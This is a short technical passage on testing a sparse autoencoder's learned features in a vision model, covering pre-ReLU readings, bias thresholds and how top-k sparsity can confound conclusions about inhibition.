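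Testing a learned feature is otherwise no harder than testing a channel. At one position it gives a single number for an image, so an investigator can show it one element, add more, and vary their spacing and phase. The investigator should read this number before the encoder's ReLU, because the bias and ReLU can create a threshold that the layer itself doesn't have. If each element adds 1 to a feature's value and the encoder's bias is −3, the feature will ignore one element and respond to nine, like the summing unit. In an autoencoder that keeps only the 32 largest activations, a feature can also drop to zero because other features have grown stronger, so a weaker response to a full pattern would not prove that neighbouring elements inhibit it.
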